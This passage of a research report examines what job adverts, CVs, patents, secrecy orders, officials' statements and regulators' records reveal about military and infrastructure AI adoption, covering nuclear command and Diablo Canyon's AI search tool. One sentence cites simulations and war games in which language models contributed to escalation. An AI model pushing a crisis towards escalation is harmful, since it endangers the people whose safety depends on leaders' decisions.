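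The advert pointed to a system that American forces do use, as the war with Iran showed, but it gave little indication of how heavily they use it. Maven is also an easy test because so much about it is already public. An advert for an obscure system that officials acknowledged only later would be a harder test.

Most adverts are less helpful. One employer on ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, wanted someone with a Secret clearance to build AI for a platform that helps planners schedule maintenance and manage stock. The inventory system and forecasting displays already existed, so part of the platform was probably working before the AI was ready. The clearance and a reference to "fleet readiness" suggest a military customer, but the fleet could be ships, aircraft or trucks. A researcher could not match that description to a particular programme.

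On its AI website, the Pentagon called for a chief AI architect to build infrastructure for training and running models "at scale", but the job listing was still "coming soon". The appeal is therefore evidence only of stated interest. Even a formal listing shows that the employer has yet to fill the role, and outsiders seldom learn whether anyone took the job.

### Counting federal adverts

Counts of adverts can show whether a government is trying to hire more AI staff, but they depend on how researchers collect and sort them. Brookings collected more than 165,000 adverts from USAJobs, the federal government's recruitment site, covering January 2016 to March 2026. The adverts were in seven official job categories where AI staff were most likely to work, including computer science, statistics and programme analysis. Brookings then removed non-technical jobs and routine IT work, using keywords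 that a language model had drafted and a researcher had revised. This left more than 56,000 technical adverts, of which a little over 1,600, or just under 3 per cent, explicitly mentioned AI.

Duplicates can inflate such a count. Employers often put the same vacancy on several websites, and federal agencies may post it once for the public and again for existing staff. Researchers can find copies by matching vacancy numbers or, where there are none, the employer, location and most of the text. The dates of the copies are worth keeping, because an employer that keeps renewing a vacancy may be unable to fill it. Brookings's account of the method doesn't mention removing duplicates. One advert can also cover several jobs, which makes the count too low.

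The number of adverts mentioning AI rose from zero in 2016 to 184 in 2021 and 318 in 2024, when they made up about 8 per cent of technical adverts. Some of the later growth came from a hiring drive that President Biden ordered in October 2023. Officials expected it to bring in about 250 people by summer 2024 and planned to hire 500 more by September 2025. But new federal staff are easier to dismiss during probation, and the Trump administration began cutting the workforce in early 2025. Brookings could not tell how many of the new AI staff had left. The 2024 adverts are therefore poor evidence of how much expertise agencies had a year later.

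From the start of 2025 to March 2026, the government posted only 160 adverts for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. The drop in adverts does not show a drop in adoption, since agencies' published lists of AI uses grew sharply in 2025. Agencies were hiring fewer people of all kinds, and contractors do much of the work on AI. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72 per cent of the deployed uses for which agencies said who had developed the AI. Jobs building those systems are more likely to appear in company adverts than on USAJobs.

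Brookings also found that some recent adverts for jobs meant to speed up AI adoption don't mention AI or technology at all. It was concerned that suitable people may not apply, but a search for AI terms will also miss these jobs. Brookings didn't say how many there were, so the 1,600 can't be adjusted to include them. A search can also pick up unrelated jobs, because an agency can mention AI in a standard paragraph about its mission.

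The Pentagon itself would struggle to produce a better count of its AI staff. FEDweek reported that GAO found the department had not assigned anyone to finish defining and identifying its AI workforce. The department could not determine which positions required AI skills or who should count as an AI worker.

### Public CVs and ICWatch

People who work on a system may describe it on a public CV or a networking site such as LinkedIn. These descriptions can be better evidence than a job advert because they cover work already done, although people exaggerate their roles and leave old entries online.

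The best-known attempt to use CVs in this way is ICWatch, a database of people in the American intelligence world. Transparency Toolkit, the group that made it, was interested in surveillance rather than AI, but the same method could find people who work on a military AI system. The group searched LinkedIn for intelligence agencies, contractors and known code words. It collected 27,094 public profiles, according to the launch announcement that Forno (2015) forwarded to a mailing list in *ICWatch*. M.C., one of the makers, explained in the conference talk *Collect It All* that the search terms included code words from documents Edward Snowden had leaked. ClearanceJobs reported that the searches also turned up programmes the group had not heard of.

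Chris Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union had pointed out almost two years earlier that LinkedIn profiles contained the names of classified programmes. Techdirt's *Transparency Watch Releases Searchable Database Of 27,000 US Intelligence Workers* (2015) defended ICWatch on the ground that it only simplified a task anyone could already do. This is true, but a searchable collection of names, photographs and employers also makes it easier to pick out individuals to harass, blackmail or attack.

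The makers presented ICWatch as a way to understand surveillance programmes. WikiLeaks began hosting the database, and its founder, Julian Assange, discussed on Democracy Now! how it could also help identify individuals connected with the American "kill list". WikiLeaks later published a similar database of as many as 9,300 profiles of Immigration and Customs Enforcement staff, after GitHub and Medium had taken it down, according to IAPP's *WikiLeaks published LinkedIn accounts of ICE employees*.

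Someone tracking AI seldom needs to publish names. A researcher could report that six people at one base listed the same targeting software without identifying them. Readers would then have to trust the count, as they have to trust CSET's reading of the Chinese requests it withheld. That seems a reasonable trade-off, since people who post a CV to find work have not agreed to appear in a register of intelligence staff. Some of the people in ICWatch probably had only a loose connection with secret work.

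### How researchers find military AI patents

Patents usually contain much more technical detail than job adverts, but they can take longer to appear. Most patent offices publish an application about 18 months after the first filing, whether or not they have granted a patent. Counts for the most recent year and a half are therefore incomplete and can show a fall in filings that never happened. In December 2026, a researcher could expect a nearly complete set of applications only up to about June 2025.

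Chinese military patent applications can appear sooner, because applicants in China can request early publication. In June 2025, *Artificial Eyes* (Haver 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, already described several applications from September to December 2024.

Patent offices assign codes to each application based on its subject matter. In one widely used system, G06N covers computing based on special models such as neural networks, while F41 and F42 cover weapons and ammunition. No single code covers military AI. Software that recognises tanks in photographs, for example, could have a code for image analysis and none for weapons.

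Researchers also look at who applied for each patent. The National University of Defense Technology is easy to identify as part of China's military. The Ordnance Science and Research Academy of China is harder to identify because its name does not show that it belongs to Norinco, a large state-owned arms company. Universities are even harder to classify, since one with military funding may also do a lot of civilian research.

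Total patent counts are a weak indicator of military strength. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025) analyses AI patents from 2010 to 2023 and finds that China leads in volume while the United States leads in influence, as measured by citations. *Patents and Artificial Intelligence* (Thomas and Murdick, 2020), an introduction to the subject for CSET, recommends patent data for identifying which areas of AI are developing rapidly, which countries are active and which organisations are behind the key inventions. These uses all concern invention rather than adoption.

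### A European study that found no link

*Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* shows how much a patent search can miss. The paper examined whether AI was spreading from civilian work into European weapons. It used 5,365 patents from EU countries, dated from January 2008 to June 2018, in patent classes G06N for AI and F41 and F42 for weapons. Of these, 724 cited other patents, with 2,438 citations in total. If weapons designers were building on AI inventions, some of the weapons patents should have cited AI patents, but there were no citations between the two groups.

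They then compared German patents by company, in case they had missed a connection by using the codes. They counted a company as military if it earned more than $840 million a year from arms or if arms made up more than half of its sales, and used their own judgement when there were no figures. Among the AI patents, they found one case of a defence company citing another (Airbus citing Lockheed Martin) and three of civilian organisations citing defence companies.

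The patent citations missed some military AI work, so these results don't show that the European arms industry had no AI. The researchers also read 13 public documents from the website of Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute with civilian and military customers, and found specific military AI applications that the institute had developed in close cooperation with military bodies.

Patent citations are a narrow measure because they record only knowledge taken from other patents. An arms company can hire AI engineers, buy a software licence or use a published algorithm without citing any AI patent. It may also keep the work confidential. The German arms company Rheinmetall cited its own patents 231 times, which suggests that some weapons makers draw heavily on their own earlier work. A job advert for a machine-learning engineer at such a company might be better evidence of its interest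 in AI than its patent citations.

### What Chinese military patents show

Haver's study is more useful for seeing what military organisations want AI to do. The four applications below all concern language models for intelligence work.

| Applicant | Filed | Proposed use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordnance Science and Research Academy, part of Norinco | October 2024 | Help with every stage of intelligence work, from planning to evaluation |
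| Military Science Information Research Center, part of the PLA | December 2024 | Write Chinese news briefs from English-language websites |
| NUDT, part of the PLA | October 2024 | Process satellite images |
| Systems Engineering Institute, part of the PLA | September 2024 | Summarise information from open sources |

The Norinco academy's application is the most ambitious. The academy proposed adapting ChatGLM, an openly available Chinese language model, with data from spies, intercepted signals, satellite images, technical intelligence and public sources. It would organize this material into nine datasets, used to adapt the model and keep its information current, and military specialists would check some of the training examples. The patent office found the invention patentable and granted the application in May 2025, but this does not show that the academy ever assembled the secret data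 or that an intelligence unit used the model.

A patent application does not always make clear whether the applicant has used the technology it describes. The Systems Engineering Institute referred to Gopher, a model that Google DeepMind never released to the public. NUDT repeatedly put OpenAI's logo in its diagrams, but Haver could not tell whether the university had used OpenAI's tools. NUDT also referred repeatedly to Meta's Llama models, which it could download. Someone searching for the names of foreign models could mistake any of these references for evidence of use.

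Haver took the applications as a sign that the PLA was probably serious about testing and using language models for intelligence. That seems right, since several PLA organisations had put effort into the same problem. Haver also found a Chinese contractor's claim to have supplied the PLA with an intelligence tool based on DeepSeek. This is more direct evidence of adoption than a patent, but Haver warned that such companies have reason to exaggerate how well their products work. Haver concluded that it was still unclear how far the PLA would adopt the technology.

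Patents can be better evidence of what equipment researchers already have. Taipei Times (2025) published a Reuters review of hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records. The review found 35 patent applications over two years in which academics at NUDT and seven other universities with a history of defence research referred to using Nvidia's A100 chips, and 15 from the same institutions that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. In June 2025 the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering applied for a patent on a system that detects targets in images taken from a distance, and stated that it had trained the model on A100s.

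A statement that researchers trained a model on A100s is stronger evidence of access than a request to buy them, but it does not show that anyone broke the export rules. Reuters could not determine whether the chips had reached China before the United States restricted them in 2022, and researchers may use chips that belong to someone else.

Patents can show research into a military use of AI without confirming that the military has adopted it. Reuters found a 2025 patent filing in which Beihang University, known for military aviation research, described using DeepSeek to improve a drone swarm's decisions when targeting small, slow, low-flying aircraft. The filing is good evidence that researchers were working on the problem, but it does not show whether they had tried the method on real drones or whether the PLA wanted to buy it. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in its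 documents existed, and the universities and companies behind the patents did not answer its questions.

Test results in a patent can make an invention sound closer to use than it is. Inbox.lv's *China Trains AI to Control Weapons Using the Experience of Hawks* summarises a Wall Street Journal report about Chinese engineers who trained defending drones to pick out the most vulnerable attackers, as hawks do, and trained the attacking drones to evade them, as pigeons do. In a five-against-five test, the defenders destroyed every attacker in 5.3 seconds, and the engineers received a patent in April 2024. Such a test could take place entirely in simulation, where wind, jamming and dead batteries don't affect the drones.

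Researchers use swarm patents because better evidence is scarce. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute surveyed unclassified patents after finding that China had not published doctrine or research plans showing how its forces meant to use swarms. The patents can show which problems Chinese engineers consider worth solving, but military units may never receive the patented technology.

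### Inventions that stay secret

The most sensitive inventions may never appear in a patent database. In the United States, the patent office must issue a secrecy order when the head of an interested agency decides that publication would harm national security. According to USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), an order lasts up to a year, but agencies can have it renewed repeatedly. While it is in force, the office does not publish the application or grant a patent.

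Patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 356 new secrecy orders in fiscal 2024, up from 125 the year before. The Navy sponsored 168 of them and the Air Force 113. New orders of the type used for classified information rose from 8 to 94. By the end of the year, 6,471 orders were in effect. The figures aren't broken down by technology, so outsiders can't tell whether AI contributed to the increase.

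An invention doesn't necessarily become public when its secrecy order ends. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) asked the patent office whether any inventions released from secrecy that year had since received patents, and the office had no record of any. Researchers therefore can't assume that inventions kept secret today will eventually appear in their data.

China has a separate system of national defence patents. Applications stay confidential until the government declassifies them, according to regulations posted in English by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. The system excludes inventions that the state considers top secret. Under the same regulations, the defence patent office announces declassifications in an internal bulletin and passes the patents to the ordinary patent office, which then announces them publicly.

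Go Taikonauts (2018) reported that in April 2018 the Chinese military declassified information about 4,038 defence patents selected from the previous three years, so China must have been granting at least 1,300 a year on average. The release included each patent's title, number, holder and subject code, and the main subjects included radar, satellite navigation and communications. The PLA applications in Haver's study went through the ordinary patent system, so they cover work that military organisations were willing to let foreigners read.

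## What do officials' statements tell us about AI in nuclear command?

Few public contracts, job adverts or patents deal with AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), so outsiders depend heavily on what officials choose to say. American commanders have said since 2024 that they want to use AI in NC3, and several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. These statements are good evidence of interest in AI but poor evidence that it is already in use, and the promises rule out far fewer uses of AI than they seem to.

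### The parts of nuclear command

"AI in NC3" can mean many things. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate that American NC3 alone consists of more than 200 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Most of them also serve conventional forces.

| Part of NC3 | What it does | What AI could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Detects attacks with satellites and radars | Combine sensor data, tell warheads from decoys | It reports an attack that isn't happening or misses a real one |
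| Decision support | Shows leaders what is happening and what they could do | Summarise intelligence, compare options | Leaders under pressure trust a distorted summary |
| Planning | Matches weapons to targets | Update target lists, draft options quickly | A plan rests on false or outdated information |
| Communications | Carries orders and reports | Choose a route for each message | An order to fire or stop arrives late or not at all |
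| Release | Authenticates the order and launches the weapon | Launch without a human order | A nuclear war starts by mistake |

Early-warning systems have relied on automation for decades. In 1983 a malfunction in the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system produced a false report of an American missile attack (Su, Wan and colleagues, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, 2025). The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Newer AI might filter out such an error or make it look more convincing, and it would be hard to know which in advance because nuclear crises have been too rare to provide much training data. Agahi, in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), writes that American early warning is still semi-automated and thinks AI could improve how it processes, verifies and presents information.

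Errors can also spread from one part of NC3 to another. Saltini and colleagues describe a sequence in which sensors detect a launch, decision-support software assesses the situation, and targeting software reorders its list of targets. A false detection could therefore change the president's options before anyone has questioned it.

Shanahan (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the automatic release of nuclear weapons is the use of AI people fear most, but that it is fairly easy to define and forbid. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran Project Maven, worries more about AI that subtly shapes what leaders believe.

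### What each speaker gains

A government that pledges to keep humans in control reassures its own public and can press its rivals to do the same. According to Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended in 2021 that Washington affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that it seek similar commitments from Russia and China. But a pledge is easy to make if nobody can check it, and it describes a government's intentions rather than what its equipment does.

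Testimony to Congress is usually more reliable. Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, and members can compare what a commander says in public with secret briefings. But the commander is usually asking for money too. In 2025 Vice Admiral Richard Correll, the nominee to lead US Strategic Command, answered written questions from the Senate Armed Services Committee (*Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*). He said he would support full funding to modernise nuclear forces and agreed that the defence budget should grow by at least 3 to 5 per cent a year in real terms, though a nominee could hardly have answered differently.

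Officers who plan future equipment have the strongest reason to talk up AI. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) reports that Major General Ty Neuman, director of plans and requirements at Air Force Global Strike Command, told a conference in March 2025 that if the military didn't consider AI, "we're going to lose". Neuman's opinion matters because his command is responsible for 68 per cent of Strategic Command's nuclear command and control systems, by Correll's count. But he was describing what he wanted the next generation of NC3 to include. Conference remarks also get less scrutiny than testimony, and an Air Force colonel had to take back a 2023 remark about an AI drone.

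Denials are most useful when they are specific. In November 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said that his headquarters did not have a WOPR and never would. WOPR is the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*. Cotton would have faced serious consequences if anyone had caught him lying, so this is fairly good evidence that Strategic Command has no machine that can order a launch. His denial doesn't rule out other uses of AI, and he also said that he wanted AI to help with intelligence and with tracking the status of his forces.

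Leaks can reveal what no official would announce, but leakers may be trying to save a programme or stop one. Leaks are also hard to check, because most come without any record to compare them with. An exception was Reuters' 2018 report on secret Pentagon work on AI for finding nuclear missiles, where readers could compare what the sources said with budget documents.

### Four questions about Strategic Command's statements

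Four questions help to establish how much a statement shows:

- Which function of NC3 is it about?
- What stage of adoption has the AI reached?
- Who controls the result?
- What else confirms it?

The table applies the first three questions to remarks by Neuman and by the two most recent heads of Strategic Command.

| Speaker and occasion | Function | Stage | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton, speech, October 2024 | Decision support | In development | Humans lead and decide |
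| Cotton, talk at CSIS, November 2024 | Planning, intelligence, status of forces | Stated interest | The president says what he wants, and staff return with options |
| Neuman, conference, March 2025 | Communications | Stated interest | The president gives the order, and AI picks its route |
| Cotton, Senate testimony, March 2025 | Decision support and the wider "nuclear systems architecture" | Stated interest, with a call for more staff | A human stays "in the loop" |
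| Correll, symposium, 2026 | Not specified | "Integrating", in a reporter's summary | Not reported |

Cotton's October 2024 speech is the best evidence that work had begun, because he said Strategic Command was "developing" AI tools to support decisions. In his testimony five months later, he said the command "will use" AI to speed up human decisions and needed data scientists and computing platforms to do it. He also saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that AI, as he understood the term, was not yet an established part of it. According to Saltini and colleagues, this was the first time the command had devoted a section of its annual statement to NC3 and AI, which is another sign of growing interest.

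Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025) presents Correll's focus on technology as a continuation of Cotton's. In the NC3 section of his answers to the Senate, Correll promised to "explore all possible technologies" but did not mention AI. The senators hadn't asked about AI in that section, so the omission means little.

At Strategic Command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, Correll said that the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems, Salem reported in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. Salem listed these as separate efforts, so the remark doesn't show that AI had entered NC3. The officials who said "developing", "will use" and "integrating" were not all talking about the same thing, so their statements don't show three steps towards deployment.

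These statements are also hard to confirm because they include no product name, supplier or delivery date that outsiders could look for in contracts or job adverts.

Experts have drawn opposite conclusions from much the same evidence. In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision-making procedures. This is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony, part of which Shanahan quotes, and even harder to reconcile with Neuman's remarks. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues had called it "highly likely" that cutting-edge AI was already being integrated. They relied partly on agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let American nuclear laboratories test the companies' models. But those laboratories design and maintain warheads, and they don't run the systems that warn of attack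 or carry orders.

American commanders clearly intended to use AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but no one had publicly confirmed that they were using newer kinds of AI there. Whether NC3 already used AI also depends on the definition, since a broad enough one would include the automation that missile warning systems have used for decades.

### What governments have promised

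On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time China had officially applied its calls for human control to nuclear weapons specifically. The statement isn't binding, and it covers only the decision. According to a photo caption in Shanahan's article, the two men agreed more broadly that AI must never replace human judgement in the "authorization or execution" of a launch. Execution includes sending the order to the missile crews, a step where Neuman wants AI to help.

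Britain and France made a broader commitment in a 2022 UN working paper with the United States. The three governments promised "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and decision support but, as Shanahan points out, the paper doesn't mention AI. Britain's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, also from 2022, promises human political control of British nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in strategic systems, so it openly leaves room for such use.

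The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review contains almost the same commitment as the joint paper, to keep a human "in the loop". The Trump administration published no new review in 2025, but Cotton repeated the commitment in his March 2025 testimony, two months after Trump took office. His testimony is better evidence of current policy than the 2022 review. The United States also considered asking other countries to adopt similar language. A draft of the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy included such language, but the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

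China's wording has changed twice. In 2021 it told the UN that "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control, without specifying which. The 2024 statement named nuclear weapons, but a white paper on arms control in November 2025 went back to "relevant weapons systems". Saalman takes this as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could change. The white paper may also have used the general term simply because it covers many kinds of weapons.

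The American promise of human control is also ambiguous, because most of NC3 serves both nuclear and conventional forces. For conventional weapons, the Pentagon requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than human control, and it is unclear which standard applies to a shared network.

### How AI can shape a human decision

Suppose a satellite picks up heat from a possible missile launch. AI compares the signal with radar data and reports a probable attack. A language model summarises what the enemy seems to want, and planning software ranks the possible responses. The president reads the summary, chooses the top option and gives the order, and AI selects the route for sending it to the crews. This would be consistent with the Biden–Xi statement because a human made the decision, even though software shaped almost everything the president knew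 when making it.

The 2022 commitments are stricter, since humans would have to take part in every "critical" action along the way. But the governments did not say which actions are critical, or whether an officer who glances at a screen and clicks "accept" has taken part. Su and colleagues found that states still have not clearly defined which actions must remain under human oversight. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that future agreements need to turn the principle into operational safeguards, though checking those safeguards is a separate problem.

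Neuman's remarks show how little a human in the loop might be able to do. He said that a human must be there to make sure the data was right, because corrupted data could mislead the AI. But he had already said that human operators would need AI because they would not be able to tell which communication routes were compromised. At least when choosing routes, the human would be checking something that, by Neuman's own account, humans can't judge.

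Speed creates a similar problem. Cotton said he would like to return with options in "a couple of minutes" instead of "a couple of hours" if a president asked for a plan. Staff could use the time saved to check the options more carefully, or the president could decide sooner, and either would be consistent with a pledge of human control.

AI can also influence nuclear decisions from outside NC3. Shanahan warns that leaders may not realise AI has shaped their understanding of a crisis. He mentions Project Maven's computer-vision models as one possible source of this influence. The Maven Smart System is already in routine use, so there is much stronger evidence of AI in the systems around NC3 than inside it.

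AI might also reach nuclear warning through Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, without anyone announcing that it had entered NC3. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in the shield's command system. Correll told senators that Strategic Command was working on Golden Dome's requirements, including those for attack warning and assessment.

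People disagree about whether any of this would make nuclear war less likely. Better warning could expose false alarms and give leaders more time to think. According to a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, summarised by Saalman, better reconnaissance could give mistrustful governments more credible information about one another, but it could also find the mobile launchers that a country relies on to strike back. A government that expected to lose those launchers would be under pressure to fire first.

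Shanahan adds that people under stress tend to trust machines too much. He thinks AI could improve warning and make warheads safer, but that the risks of speeding up launch decisions or reducing human involvement in them probably outweigh these benefits. Su and colleagues also cite studies and war games in which language models contributed to escalation. Those results come from simulations and may not show how a real government would use the models, but they are a reason to be wary of letting a chatbot rank a president's options.

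### SIPRI's survey of three countries

Saalman's February 2026 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) is a useful attempt to compare China, India and the United States. She examined official documents from all three, along with technical, media and industry reports. She looked separately at each country's policies, its positions on international rules, and its nuclear and nuclear-related weapons, which she grouped by what AI might do for them.

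She found that the United States publishes the most about AI and nuclear weapons, with China a distant second. Indian officials mostly avoid the subject. A 2022 Indian government report on military AI doesn't contain the word "nuclear", and Indian envoys to the UN refused to discuss the connection with her. We can't infer from this silence whether India uses AI in its nuclear forces.

Because official policies are so vague, Saalman argues for comparing countries by particular functions of AI, such as guidance or surveillance. That seems sensible, but her executive summary can make plausible uses of AI in individual weapons look confirmed. The summary says China "has integrated" precision guidance and manoeuvrability into the DF-26 missile and hypersonic glide vehicles. The main text says only that AI "has the potential" to improve the guidance of Chinese missiles, and that the DF-26's accuracy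 "would be enhanced" by it. The summary also includes the H-6N and H-20 bombers, which according to the main text "may have some level of AI inclusion".

Some of the evidence is well documented but only loosely connected to nuclear weapons. For example, Saalman cites the 4Paradigm contract from CSET's 2021 study, but that model was for battalion and company commanders, who rank far below anyone deciding on nuclear war. She infers a nuclear connection because much of China's AI for command and intelligence could also be used for nuclear planning.

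The American list is similarly broad and includes an AI-piloted drone and the F-35 fighter. It shows where AI might affect nuclear forces, but it can't be used to count AI systems in NC3.

### Russia's Perimeter

Russia has a system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union put into service in the mid-1980s so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. According to David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the high command failed, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the remaining missiles. Hoffman writes that the Soviets considered a fully automatic version but decided to keep the crew.

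In 2011 the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, Sergei Karakaev, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, existed and was on combat duty. Former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the system in July 2025 during an online quarrel with Donald Trump. Both men had an interest in making Americans believe in Perimeter, since the threat of certain retaliation deters only an enemy who knows about it. But people who had worked on Soviet nuclear command had described the system long before Karakaev spoke, so it almost certainly existed.

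None of this shows that Perimeter uses modern AI. Hoffman's account describes fixed rules about explosions and lost contact, which 1980s equipment could apply without learning from data. The known design includes a crew and has no learning software, so it doesn't match descriptions of Perimeter as an AI that can start a nuclear war by itself.

Perimeter handles communications and release, and Karakaev's interview is good evidence that it had been deployed. The best public accounts of the original design leave the final step to humans, but they can't show who controls that step now. Russia may have updated the system since then, perhaps with newer AI, and would have good reason to keep that secret. To establish that Russia has updated it, a researcher would need evidence specific to the newer version, such as a contract or an account from someone who worked on it.

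## Can AI in power, water and transport systems be tracked?

Researchers can learn quite a lot about individual AI tools in power, water and transport systems, but they can't reliably count them. These systems are much less secret than nuclear command, but many of the companies that run them are private and don't have to publish what they buy. AI also often comes built into industrial equipment, as it does with office software. Regulators hold some of the best records, which they collect for other purposes, such as setting prices or investigating accidents.

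### AI that advises, detects or acts

"AI at a power plant" could mean software that searches manuals or software that opens valves. These carry different risks and leave different records.

| What the AI does | Example | Where outsiders may find it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises staff | Finds and summarises procedures | Announcements by the operator or supplier | Staff act on a wrong or incomplete answer |
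| Forecasts or detects faults | Predicts demand, warns that a generator is failing | Tenders, research reports, suppliers' case studies | It misses a fault, or false alarms distract staff |
| Acts on equipment | Adjusts a valve, balances electrical load | Safety filings, licence changes, accident reports | It does damage before anyone can step in |

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives the fullest official description of where AI fits into industrial systems. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with agencies from six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. According to the guidance, predictive models sit mostly in the lower layers of a plant's systems, near the sensors and controllers, and language models sit mostly in the business networks at the top. Some modern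 controllers already run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads.

The AI closest to the equipment is often the hardest to find. A water company that buys a controller with a small AI model inside will probably record only that it bought a controller. Language models get much more publicity, although they are further from the equipment.

### Who holds the records

An American utility with a local monopoly usually needs a state regulator to approve its prices. In this process, called a rate case, the utility files testimony to justify its costs, and most of the testimony is public. The testimony can include a software project's name and budget, but the utility may include a small AI tool in its general computing costs without naming it.

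Publicly owned utilities, which include most large American water systems, generally have to advertise big purchases. In the EU, the same applies to some private utilities with exclusive rights to supply an area. Other private operators can choose a supplier without public notice. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that American nuclear industry groups chose the supplier of a shared AI assistant through their own competitive solicitation, which a search of government tenders would not find.

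Safety regulators can be the best source on AI that controls equipment. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, and it publishes the data. These reports are strong evidence that the software was controlling vehicles on public roads. However, companies can ask the regulator to withhold some details, and the reports cover cars rather than the signals and switches that a transport network depends on.

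Searching regulators' websites has also become harder. Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, according to its *Super Intelligence* page. Someone who counts only the old term could wrongly conclude that AI has disappeared from the agency's work.

### Diablo Canyon's search tool

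Diablo Canyon is California's last working nuclear power plant. In November 2024 its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), announced that it was installing Neutron Enterprise, a generative AI tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon. The announcement, reproduced in BenitoLink's *PG&E launches generative AI solution for nuclear energy sector at Diablo Canyon*, describes Neutron as a tool for finding documents. PG&E did not disclose the value of the deal, according to Reuters' *California's only nuclear plant to use AI*.

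The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) gives the best account of how separate Neutron is from the reactor controls. PG&E installed eight Nvidia H100 chips at the plant and set up the software without cloud access, so that sensitive documents would stay on site. At first, staff could search only public regulatory documents. PG&E planned to add the plant's own instructions and reports later, along with short AI summaries. Maureen Zawalick, a PG&E vice president, called Neutron a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker". Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, said there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running a nuclear plant "right now".

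The start of the tool's use can be dated roughly from the records. A PG&E representative said regular use began in August 2025, according to KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon's future to an independent safety committee* (2026). By that autumn PG&E had opened the tool to all 1,300 workers at the plant, according to Business Insider's *California's last nuclear power plant has turned to AI* (2026). An earlier pilot more likely took place in early 2025 than in the first half of 2024, the date Business Insider gives. PG&E and Atomic Canyon only began formal talks in spring 2024, and the chips arrived at the end of that year.

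Neutron can still affect safety without operating the controls. Zawalick told Business Insider that collecting the records for an investigation of a safety valve would typically have taken 12 people about 180 days, but that with Neutron they could do it in 40 days. If the search missed an important record, engineers could draw the wrong conclusion about the valve. Lauderdale pointed out that workers could go back to the old way of searching if Neutron failed to find something, but they would first have to notice that something was missing. None of these accounts gives Neutron's error rate.

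Most of this evidence comes from the buyer and the seller, who both want the tool to look safe. Diablo Canyon also has an independent three-member safety committee, which visits the plant and holds public meetings, according to a document from California's utility regulator, the CPUC. The committee first learned of the deal from the media. A representative then made two fact-finding visits, and the committee reported no safety concerns. In February 2026 its consultant Richard McWhorter, who had seen a demonstration, told the committee that PG&E had emphasised that people made the decisions and checked Neutron's answers. He still recommended frequent reviews because the technology could affect safety. The committee provides useful outside scrutiny, although McWhorter was partly repeating what PG&E had told him.

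The state also publishes a yearly assessment of the plant, but the listed contents of the California Energy Commission's *Diablo Canyon Power Plant Operations Assessment Report 2026 Update* (2026) are outages, costs, revenues, staff losses and the plant's contribution to electricity supply. The committee's agendas are more useful for tracking AI. An October 2025 agenda, posted by the campaign group Mothers for Peace, includes an item on current and future uses of AI at the plant.

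Headlines were less precise than the records. Al-Sibai's *California Nuclear Power Plant Deploys Generative AI Safety System* is about a document search tool, but its title suggests that the tool protects the reactor. The Markup called the tool the first use of AI at a nuclear plant in its headline, while PG&E had claimed only the first on-site use of *generative* AI at an American nuclear plant.

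When the deal was announced, executives told Utility Dive that Neutron could eventually play a more direct part in operating plants. To connect AI to a reactor's safety systems, PG&E would very probably need the NRC to amend the plant's licence. Requests for amendments are generally public, so they would be a better sign of such a plan than another press release.

### The rest of the nuclear fleet

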